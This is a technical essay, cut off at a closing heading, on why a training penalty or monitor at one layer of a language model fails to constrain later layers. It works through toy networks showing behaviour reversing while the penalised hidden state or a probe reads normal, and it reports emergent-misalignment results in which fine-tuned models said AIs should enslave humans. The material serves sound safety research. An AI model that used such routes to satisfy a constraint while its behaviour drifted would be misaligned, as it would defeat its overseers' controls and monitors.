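# What a constraint on one layer of a neural network leaves the later layers free to do

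## Layers, hidden states and the ways to constrain them

A large language model is a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between layers, the text exists only as lists of numbers. Researchers can measure those numbers at any layer, alter them while the model runs, or train the model with a penalty that keeps them within limits. Each method applies at one point in the stack, and the later layers can still vary in what they do with the numbers they receive. This matters to safety researchers who try to control a model by restricting these numbers, because a restriction may hold perfectly at its own layer while the behaviour it was meant to prevent comes back.

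In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a 32-layer version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further on examples of bad financial advice, with a penalty added at layer 20. The penalty covered 20 selected features of that layer's output. It grew whenever one of them moved away from its value in the original model in the direction that the researchers had linked to harmful behaviour. The penalty shapes the weights of layers 1 to 20, since those layers produce the penalised output. Only the financial-advice data shapes the weights of layers 21 to 32. Even at layer 20, the penalty leaves nearly all of the output free to change, because the 20 features are a tiny share of it.

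### From tokens to logits

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of Meta language models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. A token's hidden state at layer 20 is its vector after layer 20 has added its update.

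A layer has two components, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in order. The attention block gathers information from the hidden states of the current token and the tokens before it, never from later ones. The feedforward block then works on each token separately. In symbols, for one token:

```
h(20) = h(19) + attention update + feedforward update
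```

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state after layer 20 is the embedding plus every update from layers 1 to 20. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer deletes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the stricter proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions.

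Layers 21 to 32 therefore compute everything from the layer-20 hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones, and have no other access to the prompt. Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied their penalty only at the answer tokens, but when layer 21 processes an answer token, its attention block also uses the layer-20 states of the prompt tokens, where no penalty applied.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called an output logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model draws a token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

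### Fine-tuning and what can hold it back

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on more data, which changes its weights. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to do this with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices in each layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used it with rank 16. At that rank, the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the product of two thin matrices that together hold less than one per cent as many numbers. A layer with a trainable addition can still change what it computes even though its original weights are frozen, and in their main runs every layer had such an addition.

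The penalty is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task produces harmful behaviour far outside it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

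One defence works at the output. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty, which adds to the training loss a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model:

```
loss = task loss + λ · KL(trained model, original model)
```

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and λ sets how heavily any difference is penalized. This penalty constrains the final output of the layers but does not directly limit their hidden states. It also applies to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues found that it hindered the learning of a harmless arithmetic task whose answers differed a lot from those the original model would usually give.

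They also penalized the squared distance between the trained model's hidden states and the original model's at every fifth layer. This is a representation constraint, which limits what the hidden states at a chosen layer may be. It penalizes changes to the hidden states in every direction at those layers, including useful changes.

The layer-20 penalty is far more selective, and it relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to be so. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, an SAE has an encoder that turns a hidden state into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the hidden state from that list. The entries of the list are its latents. Each latent corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, and ideally to something a person could put a name to. The SAE in the Llama experiment turns 4,096 numbers into about 131,000 latents. For each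 of the selected latents that had risen in a misaligned model, the penalty at each answer token is

```
max(0, latent now − latent in the original model)²
```

and for those that had fallen, the subtraction runs the other way round. A latent that stays put, or moves in the harmless direction, costs nothing. The remaining latents cost nothing wherever they go, and the same holds for whatever part of the hidden state the SAE fails to rebuild.

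### Reading, editing and training at a layer

Papers on model internals often use "intervening at layer 20" to describe different operations. Sorting these operations by what happens to the weights makes them easier to tell apart.

Reading a hidden state does not change the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden state at some layer and predicts a property from it, such as whether a statement is true. A monitor is a probe or other detector applied to a model in use. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers. They trained the probes separately and blocked the training signal from passing back into the network, so that measuring the hidden states could not change them. The comparison no longer holds if a developer adds a probe's score to the training loss, because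 training then changes the hidden states that the probe measures.

Editing changes the hidden state during a forward pass, which is a single run of the text through the layers. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector d, multiplied by some strength α:

```
h ← h + α · d
```

Erasure instead subtracts the hidden state's entire component along d. Both edits leave the weights unchanged, so later layers apply their usual computation to an unusual input, and removing the edit restores the original model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used steering to choose their latents. They steered the original model along each candidate direction to see whether harmful answers appeared, then steered a misaligned model in the opposite direction to see whether the harmful answers stopped.

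Of these operations, only training with a penalty at a layer changes the weights. The penalty applies only during training and is computed only from the hidden states on the training texts. After training, it no longer holds the 20 latents in place, so any lasting protection on a new prompt has to come from the weights learned under the penalty.

Some methods combine two of these. In preventive steering, which Kaczér and colleagues also tested, researchers add an "evil" direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model trains on harmful data. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights. The steering is an edit and doesn't itself change any weights, but training with it produces different weights than ordinary training would.

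### Two kinds of drift

Once weights change, it becomes useful to ask where in the network the change lies. Cut the model after layer 20. The upstream layers, 1 to 20, turn a text x into hidden states H, and the downstream layers, 21 to 32, turn H into logits:

```
H = u(x)        logits = g(H)
```

H stands for the hidden states of all the tokens so far, because of attention, as explained above. Representation drift at layer 20 is a change in H for the same text, relative to a reference model, which here is the model before fine-tuning. Downstream drift is a change in g, which means the later layers compute something different from the same H.

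Either drift can occur without the other, as a toy network with one number per layer shows. Its upstream part multiplies the input by a, and its downstream part multiplies the result by b. In the reference network, a is 2 and b is 3.

| | a | b | Hidden state for input 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Representation drift only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Downstream drift only | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
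| Both, cancelling out | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

The second and third rows give the same output, so the output alone cannot show which drift took place. A penalty that held the hidden state at 2 would rule out the second row but not the third. A penalty on the output would rule out both, but it would allow the last row, where everything inside the network has changed.

Real networks allow all of these cases. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran one version of their experiment with layers 21 to 32 frozen, which permits representation drift at layer 20 but makes downstream drift impossible. Freezing layers 1 to 20 and training the rest would do the reverse. The cancelling case follows from a theorem used in *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models. If one rotates the hidden states between a transformer's layers and rotates the weight matrices to match, the output stays exactly the same. *Output-aware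 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result and notes that it fails for standard layer normalisation, a rescaling step that first subtracts the average of the vector's entries and so treats one direction as special. The result holds for Llama models because they use a variant without the subtraction. A rotated Llama would therefore show large representation drift at layer 20 and large downstream drift after it, with no change in behaviour. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, but the example shows that measuring either drift alone does not establish that a model behaves differently.

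Both terms depend on which layer is chosen as the dividing point. In the run with frozen later layers, the hidden states at layer 25 also change because the input to layers 21 through 25 has changed, even though the weights in those layers have not. Comparing the two models' states at layer 25 on the same text would mix this inherited change with any change in the later layers themselves. To isolate downstream drift at layer 20, one has to feed the same layer-20 states into both versions of the later layers and compare the outputs.

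### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

In safety research, "deep" and "shallow" can also describe how far into a model's answer the effect of safety training extends, rather than layers of the network. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls safety training shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The paper compared chat models with their base models, which had no safety training, and found that the KL divergence between them on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training seems to have mostly taught the models how to begin a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of a set of harmful requests. When the base model was forced to start with "I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. Conversely, when the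 safety-trained models were given the first several tokens of a harmful answer, they produced harmful content more than half the time.

These results don't show which layers the safety training changed. Qi and colleagues measured output probabilities, and the model uses all its layers to produce each token, including the first token of a refusal. A change confined to the first three tokens could come from weights in layer 5, in layer 30 or spread across every layer.

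A network's hidden states can be pictured as a grid, with token positions running across and layers running up. The fine-tuning defence that Qi and colleagues propose constrains the output probabilities at the first few positions, so it acts at the top of a few columns. The layer-20 penalty acts along a single row, at every token of the answer.

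## Which weights a constraint at one layer can reach

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. If a weight has no effect on some term of the loss, its gradient for that term is zero. The weights of layers 21 to 32 have no effect on a penalty at layer 20, because the model computes the layer-20 hidden states before it uses those weights.

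### The gradient of a penalty on hidden states

Keep the division of the model after layer 20, with H = u(x) for the hidden states of all the tokens and g(H) for the logits. Let θ stand for the weights inside u and φ for the weights inside g. Fine-tuning with a penalty then minimises

```
loss = task loss( g(u(x; θ); φ) ) + λ · penalty( u(x; θ) )
```

The second term does not contain φ, so its derivative with respect to φ is zero. This holds for any λ and for any penalty formula that uses only H. The two sets of weights therefore get different gradients:

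```
gradient for θ = task gradient + λ · penalty gradient
gradient for φ = task gradient
```

A larger λ therefore does not directly restrain the downstream weights. Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave this as their reason for freezing layers 21 to 32 in one version.

When layer 20 processes a token, its attention block uses the layer-19 states of earlier tokens and nothing from layer 21 or above. A constraint on layer 20 therefore has zero gradient with respect to the weights of later layers at every position of a fixed text, however long.

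The penalty can affect φ indirectly even when its gradient with respect to φ is zero, because the task gradient for φ depends on H, which the penalty helps to shape. If the penalty stops the upstream layers from learning part of the task, the loss from that part remains, and its gradient continues to train the downstream layers to learn it. A strong penalty can therefore cause more downstream drift than a weak one.

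### Where the argument fails

Some language models use the same matrix to turn tokens into embeddings and to turn hidden states into logits. This tied matrix belongs to both θ and φ, so the penalty's gradient reaches the output layer through it. This matters only if training changes the embeddings. Ustaomeroglu and Qu attached their LoRA matrices only to the attention and feedforward weights, so the embeddings stayed fixed.

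Gradient clipping also links the two halves. To prevent sudden large steps, many training programs measure the length of the gradient over all weights together and shrink it whenever it exceeds a limit. If the penalty makes the gradient for layers 1 to 20 so large that the total length is four times the limit, the program divides every weight's gradient by four, including those in layers 21 to 32. The weights in the later layers then take smaller steps in the same direction. Optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the slowing mostly disappears if the shrinkage is steady.

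The third and most substantial exception arises when the model generates its own training texts, as it does in reinforcement learning but not in fine-tuning on fixed answers. The later layers help to choose each token, which becomes part of the input and affects the layer-20 states at later positions. The average penalty over the model's own texts therefore depends on φ. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, can't pass through the random draw of a token. But reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole texts that score well, so if the penalty counts towards the score, the later layers can learn to avoid texts on which the layer-20 states would incur it.

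### Splitting a change in output into two parts

Let primes mark the trained model, so that H′ = u′(x) are its hidden states and g′ is what its downstream layers compute. The total change in the logits is g′(H′) − g(H). Adding and subtracting g′(H) gives

```
g′(H′) − g(H) = [ g′(H′) − g′(H) ] + [ g′(H) − g(H) ]
```

The first bracket measures how representation drift changes the output of the trained downstream layers. The second measures downstream drift at the reference model's hidden states.

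The two parts can be large while their sum is zero. In the cancelling case of the earlier toy network, the multipliers are 2 and 3 before training and 4 and 1.5 after. For an input of 1, the first bracket is 6 − 3 = 3 and the second is 3 − 6 = −3.

One could equally add and subtract g(H′), the reference model's later layers applied to the trained model's states. For the same toy network, the parts are then 6 and −6. The order changes the sizes of the parts but not their sum, so a statement such as "half of the change is downstream" means little without the order used.

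Researchers can measure both middle terms by activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. For the first term, a researcher runs the reference model on a text, records its layer-20 states at every token, and puts them into the trained model at the same place. The trained model's output is then exactly g′(H). *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this cross-model patching, which uses two models and one input, from the more common kind, which uses one model and two inputs. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) takes a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, copies one layer's hidden states from one into the other, and recomputes how much more probable the preferred answer is than the rejected one. Putting base states into the tuned model gives g′(H), and putting tuned states into the base model gives g(H′). Ustaomeroglu and Qu also patched states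 from their original model into a trained one.

The patch has to cover every token, because attention also uses the states of the prompt. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) measured how much the states of earlier tokens can affect later output. For each token a transformer has processed, its KV cache stores the vectors that attention will need later. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had each original model write answers using its fine-tuned version's cache, and vice versa. After training on bad medical advice, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original never did. When the original model wrote every token using the fine-tuned model's cache, the rate was 4.8%. When the fine-tuned model used the original's cache, misalignment mostly disappeared. Skills such as extracting records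 into a set format depended mainly on the weights of the model writing the answer instead.

The cache holds vectors from all layers, so this experiment divides the model by token, not by depth. It therefore doesn't give g′(H) for layer 20. It does suggest that a penalty applied only to answer tokens, like the one at layer 20, leaves a gap, because a good deal of the effect on misalignment came from the last token of the prompt. The result may not carry over to heavier training, since the models relied less on their caches with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

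### What freezing the later layers guarantees

Freezing layers 21 to 32 makes g′ and g the same function, so the second bracket is zero and only g(H′) − g(H) remains. The maximum size of this difference depends on how sensitive g is to its input. A function is K-Lipschitz if any two inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most K·d apart. So if g is K-Lipschitz and the hidden states move by at most ε, the output moves by at most Kε.

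For a transformer, this guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The usual way to find K is to bound each layer and multiply the bounds. If each of the twelve later layers could at most double a distance, this would give a K of 2¹², or 4,096. Standard self-attention has no such bound that holds for all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and limited the weights throughout training so that a bound would exist. Their 145-million-parameter model with a K below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

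That figure is a worst case that real text may never approach. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 inside the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 inside the baseline. A developer who wants to know how much frozen later layers magnify a change would learn more by computing g(H′) on many texts than by bounding K.

The other factor, ε, is also hard to control because it measures movement of the whole of H, in all directions and at all tokens. The layer-20 penalty covers far less than that, so a penalty of zero puts no limit on ε, even with the later layers frozen.

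### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two weights shows how a model can satisfy a penalty completely and still reverse its behaviour. The input x is a single number, with a mean square of 1 over the data. The network computes

```
h1 = a·x        h2 = (1 + b)·h1        y = h2
```

The second step has the form of a transformer layer, since it adds an update, b·h1, to what it receives. At the start a = 1 and b = 0, so the second layer adds nothing and y = x. Suppose that fine-tuning data demand the opposite, y = −x, and that a developer tries to prevent this with a penalty on h1 for leaving its original value, x. With a weight of 9 on the penalty, the loss is

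```
loss = E(y + x)² + 9 · E(h1 − x)²
     = (a(1 + b) + 1)² + 9(a − 1)²
```

where E means the average over the data. The loss starts at 4. At a = 1 and b = −2 it is zero, since h1 is still exactly x and the second layer now subtracts it twice. The penalty is fully satisfied and the output has the wrong sign for every input. In terms of the split, the first bracket is zero and downstream drift accounts for the whole change of −2x.

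At the start of training, both weights have a gradient of 4, so with a step size of 0.05, the first step takes a to 0.8 and b to −0.2. The gradients differ at the second step. For a, the penalty now outweighs the task, so a rises to about 0.85, while b, which has no penalty, falls to about −0.33. Training continues until a is back at 1 and b has reached −2.

If b is frozen at 0, the loss becomes (a + 1)² + 9(a − 1)². Its derivative is 20a − 16, so the minimum is at a = 0.8. The output is then 0.8x, a little weaker than at the start but with the right sign. The frozen second layer passes its input on unchanged, so K is 1 and the output moves as far as the hidden state does. For a general penalty weight λ, the solution is a = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). Increasing λ can therefore bring the output arbitrarily close to x, whereas no value of λ prevents the reversal when b is free.

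Moving the penalty to the output gives the same protection without freezing any weights. The loss is then (m + 1)² + 9(m − 1)², where m = a(1 + b), and it is smallest at m = 0.8, whatever the individual weights are.

| What trains | Penalty on | Solution | Hidden state h1 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | h1 | a = 1, b = −2 | x | −x |
| a only | h1 | a = 0.8 | 0.8x | 0.8x |
| a and b | y | any a, b with a(1 + b) = 0.8 | ax | 0.8x |

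The constraint in the last row fixes the behaviour but does not determine the hidden state. Two solutions can produce identical outputs even though a monitor that reads h1 would find x in one (a = 1, b = −0.2) and −x in the other (a = −1, b = −1.8).

### Moving the signal within the layer

The constraint worked in the frozen case because the hidden state had only one number and the penalty covered it. If the hidden layer instead has two coordinates, (p·x, q·x), and a frozen readout adds them, then y = (p + q)x. The starting point is (p, q) = (1, 0), which again gives y = x. A penalty on the first coordinate alone leaves the second free, so the weights can move to (1, −2), which gives y = −x without incurring any penalty. This is rerouting within the layer, and freezing the readout doesn't prevent it because nothing after the hidden layer has to change.

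If the penalty covers both coordinates with the same weight of 9, the minimum lies at about (0.82, −0.18) and the output is 0.64x, so the reversal fails. A penalty on the sum p + q would also prevent the reversal, although it covers only one direction, because this readout depends only on that sum. Whether a penalty works therefore depends on whether it covers the directions that the later layers use, not on how many it covers. In a real model, those layers are nonlinear and use many directions, which can vary from input to input.

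An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the uncovered directions can matter. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which the model answered correctly 36.3% of the time before training. Earlier work had found that the model represents the numbers in such sums as positions on circles in its hidden states. Todd and colleagues trained a small addition to an early layer so that 14 coordinates of the layer-18 state at the last token would lie closer to ideal circles. They used no loss on the answers, so no weight after layer 18 received a gradient. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% that the best ordinary fine-tuning reached on the same training questions.

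Because the later layers were unchanged, the whole gain had to come through the hidden states. When Todd and colleagues copied only the 14 trained coordinates from the trained model into the original, accuracy reached just 37.3%, and copying a random set of the same size helped equally little. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The loss had acted on 14 coordinates, but the weight changes it caused had also moved others that mattered more for the answer.

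This loss pulled coordinates to new values instead of holding them still, so it isn't a direct test of rerouting. But it gives a reason to doubt that correct values at these coordinates imply correct behaviour, because changes in weights seldom move only a few chosen coordinates.

### Earlier theory on the choice of layer

Researchers who compress networks faced the question of how deep to place a constraint a decade before safety researchers did. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) trained a thin, deep "student" network to imitate a wider "teacher". They first trained the student's weights up to one hidden layer, the guided layer, to predict a hidden layer of the teacher. Then they trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs and the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, against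 90.18% for a teacher with about 9 million.

The first stage of FitNets training updates only the weights at or below the guided layer, as the gradient argument predicts. Romero and colleagues reasoned that guiding a deeper layer leaves the network less flexible and risks restricting it too much, so they recommended the middle layer. That flexibility is useful when the goal is to help a student learn well, but it also allows downstream bypass, so a developer who wants to rule out a behaviour has reason to choose a later layer. FitNets also dropped the hidden-layer loss in the second stage, so the loss gave that stage a starting point but did not hold the guided layer in place.

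In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) trained three-layer students to match twelve-layer teachers, and varied which teacher layer supplied the target for each student layer. One variant reversed the order, so the student's early layers copied the teacher's late ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, students starting from random weights scored 72.5% with the normal order, 69.3% with the reverse and 63.2% with no matching. Every student layer had a target in each matching variant, so the experiment leaves open whether it matters which layer of a network is constrained when others are not.

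Work on domain adaptation addresses that question directly. The problem there is to train a classifier on labelled data from one source, such as plain handwritten digits, so that it also works on unlabelled data from another, such as digits on coloured backgrounds. A common method adds a loss at some hidden layer that makes the two kinds of data hard to tell apart. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, asked at which layer to put it. They proved an upper bound on the error for the new data, in which two terms depend on the layer:

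```
error on new data ≤ error on labelled data
                    + divergence left at layer i
                    + complexity of layers 1 to i
                    + error of the best achievable model
```

The divergence term measures how differently the layers after i could still treat the two kinds of data. It can only fall as i moves deeper, because fewer layers remain. The complexity term measures how many ways the layers up to i could map the data, and it can only rise as i moves deeper. In the paper's example, a flexible enough encoder makes the two kinds of data coincide perfectly and classifies all the labelled data correctly, but it matches the classes the wrong way round and so gets every new example wrong.

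The experiments fit the trade-off. When Chuang and colleagues moved the loss deeper while keeping the total number of layers fixed, the error on new data first fell and then rose. The gap between good and bad positions reached 19.5% on the digits task. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019), Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka noted that the bound holds for every layer at once, and proposed aligning several layers together instead of searching for the best one.

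The two terms resemble the two failures in the small networks above. Many later layers can undo an early constraint, while a late constraint can be satisfied in an unintended way by the many layers before it. The parallel is limited because domain adaptation matches two collections of data as wholes, whereas the layer-20 penalty compares two models on each text, which is stricter for the latents it covers. The bound also concerns classification error, so the best layer for a safety penalty can't be inferred from the best layer for digits.

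### Agreement that spreads upstream

In the last row of the table above, the output was fixed but the hidden state was left open. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, August 2026) gives conditions under which fixing the output does determine what happens inside. The theory is meant to explain why networks trained separately on the same hard task, and even brains, develop similar internal representations. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's states into the other's without losing information. Under the assumptions of the paper's "zippering" theorem, two networks that are weakly aligned at a final layer must also agree at the layer before, and so on back through the network. The idea behind the proof is that if the networks differed at an earlier layer and their nonlinear steps mattered for the task, each such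 step would enlarge the difference until the outputs no longer matched.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Each layer must be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates the work of others. The theorem also allows exceptions for a set of weights so small that a random choice would land in it with probability zero. Training does not choose weights at random, though, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours the exceptions. Real networks agree only approximately, and the version of the theorem for approximate agreement also requires that no layer flattens any direction completely. The permitted error then multiplies from layer to layer, much as Lipschitz bounds do. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that agreement up to an affine map spreads through the residual stream, but agreement between individual coordinates holds only inside the attention and feedforward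 blocks.

Even if a fine-tuned language model met all these conditions, the theorem would be less useful to a safety researcher than its name for the phenomenon suggests. It applies from later layers to earlier ones, so a constraint at layer 20 might determine something about layers 1 to 19 but nothing about layers 21 to 32. Its definition of agreement is also loose. Multiplying by −1 is an affine map, so the network with output −x counts as aligned with the one with output x. The two-coordinate network is not minimal, because both coordinates are multiples of the same number. Large models probably have some redundancy of this kind, although Yamins and Nayebi argue that harder tasks leave less of it than the number of parameters suggests.

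### When information cannot come back

Later layers can't undo a constraint that removes all information about a property from the hidden states. Suppose Z is a property a text may have, such as containing a trigger word, and the hidden states H have the same distribution whether or not the text has it. The later layers, g, compute their output from H alone, so the output also has the same distribution in both cases. More generally, by the data processing inequality, the output can't contain more information about Z than H does. When H contains none, no choice of weights in g can make the model behave differently when the trigger is present, however long g is trained.

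The condition applies to H as a whole, so a trace of Z at any one token, including a prompt token, is enough to break it, however small the trace is. If a coordinate is 0.001 when Z is present and −0.001 when it is absent, a penalty on its squared size is almost zero, but a later layer with a weight of 1,000 can scale it up to ±1. The bound of Kε does not rule this out, because K is fixed only while g is frozen.

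The condition also doesn't cover behaviour that needs no information about the text. A model that gives harmful advice on every subject doesn't have to detect anything in the prompt. Its later layers can hold that tendency in their weights, just as b = −2 in the small network reversed the output for every x. Removing information from H can therefore prevent a model only from being harmful selectively.

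Methods that erase a property from hidden states often aim only to make it unreadable to linear probes, but later layers can still recover a property erased this way. For example, suppose the hidden state is (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, and let Z be true when the two coordinates have the same sign. The average hidden state is (0, 0) whether Z is true or false, and a linear probe trained by logistic regression predicts 50% for every point. The hidden state still determines Z, because the absolute value of the sum of the coordinates is 2 when Z is true and 0 when it is false. A feedforward block needs only two units to compute this value.

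*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives a general account of such cases by measuring the information that a limited class of predictors can extract, whereas ordinary information theory assumes unlimited computation. An encrypted message still contains all of its content in the ordinary sense, but a reader who can't decrypt it can extract almost none. Under the limited measure, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. A linear probe at layer 20 is a limited predictor in this sense, and twelve more transformer layers can do much computation that the probe can't.

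Even a single final linear layer, such as a language model's output layer, can bring back a linearly unreadable property, contrary to what some earlier papers assumed. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that leakage is limited when the final classifier chooses between two labels, but not when it chooses among more. In the four-point example, a linear classifier with four labels can identify the point's quadrant, which determines Z. The theorem shows that with enough labels, the property can be recovered almost completely, and a language model's output layer has one label for every token in its vocabulary.

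## What probes and the logit lens show at different depths

Comparing linear probes trained at every layer of a network shows where a property becomes easy to read from the activations. It doesn't show whether the later layers use that property. In several experiments, the answer readable at a middle layer differed from the one the model gave.

### Running a probe at every layer

Alain and Bengio set the pattern for these sweeps. The researcher runs labelled inputs through a trained network, records the hidden state h(k) after each layer k, and trains a separate classifier on each layer's states:

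```
label probabilities at layer k = softmax(W_k · h(k) + c_k)
```

Here W_k and c_k are the probe's own weights. The researcher then tests each probe on inputs held back from its training and plots the error against depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the sixteenth. The later layers make more of the information about the picture readable by a linear classifier, although they add no new information about it.

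Probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network. In a small digit classifier whose weights were still random, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell with depth from 8% to 2%.

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The hidden states can't reflect these made-up tags, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

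| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy, but the second can memorise nearly anything. The control also changes how the layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

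Selectivity can mislead for some kinds of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task can come only from the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average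 AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Properties that are decodable but unused

A good control result rules out the possibility that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations, but it doesn't show whether the model's later layers use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe on the simplest network could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, almost the same as for a network trained on mixed tenses (82.4%).

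Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%, against 50% for guessing. Nothing in training pushed the networks to remove the tense information, so it stayed. The same can easily happen in a transformer's residual stream.

Experiments on newer models remove features to test directly whether the model uses what a probe reads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features of Llama-3.2-1B contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token, for four concepts including sentiment and truthfulness. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe never changed the model's top token. Removing those that contributed only to the output changed it every time and left the probe's score near its usual value. Some of this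 separation is due to the method, because the paper chose each group for its effect on one of the two results, and it excluded features that contributed to both. Even so, a monitor that relies on the probe-only features could report a change that makes no difference to the next token.

A probe's weights don't reliably show which features affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a True/False probe down into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their match to the probe and how strongly they were active changed it 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often.

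Probing every layer can also fail to show where a property takes effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Editing the hidden states along a single related direction had its largest effect at layer 5, although the probe scored the same there as at every other layer.

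Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which states affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the states at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them no longer had an effect.

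A model's final layer can contain the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer, using trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from a long prompt. The probe found the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate for guessing. Only the output matrix comes after that layer, and it gives most weight to directions that strongly favour some token. The right value was present in directions that had too little influence on the logits to determine the answer.

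### The logit lens and the tuned lens

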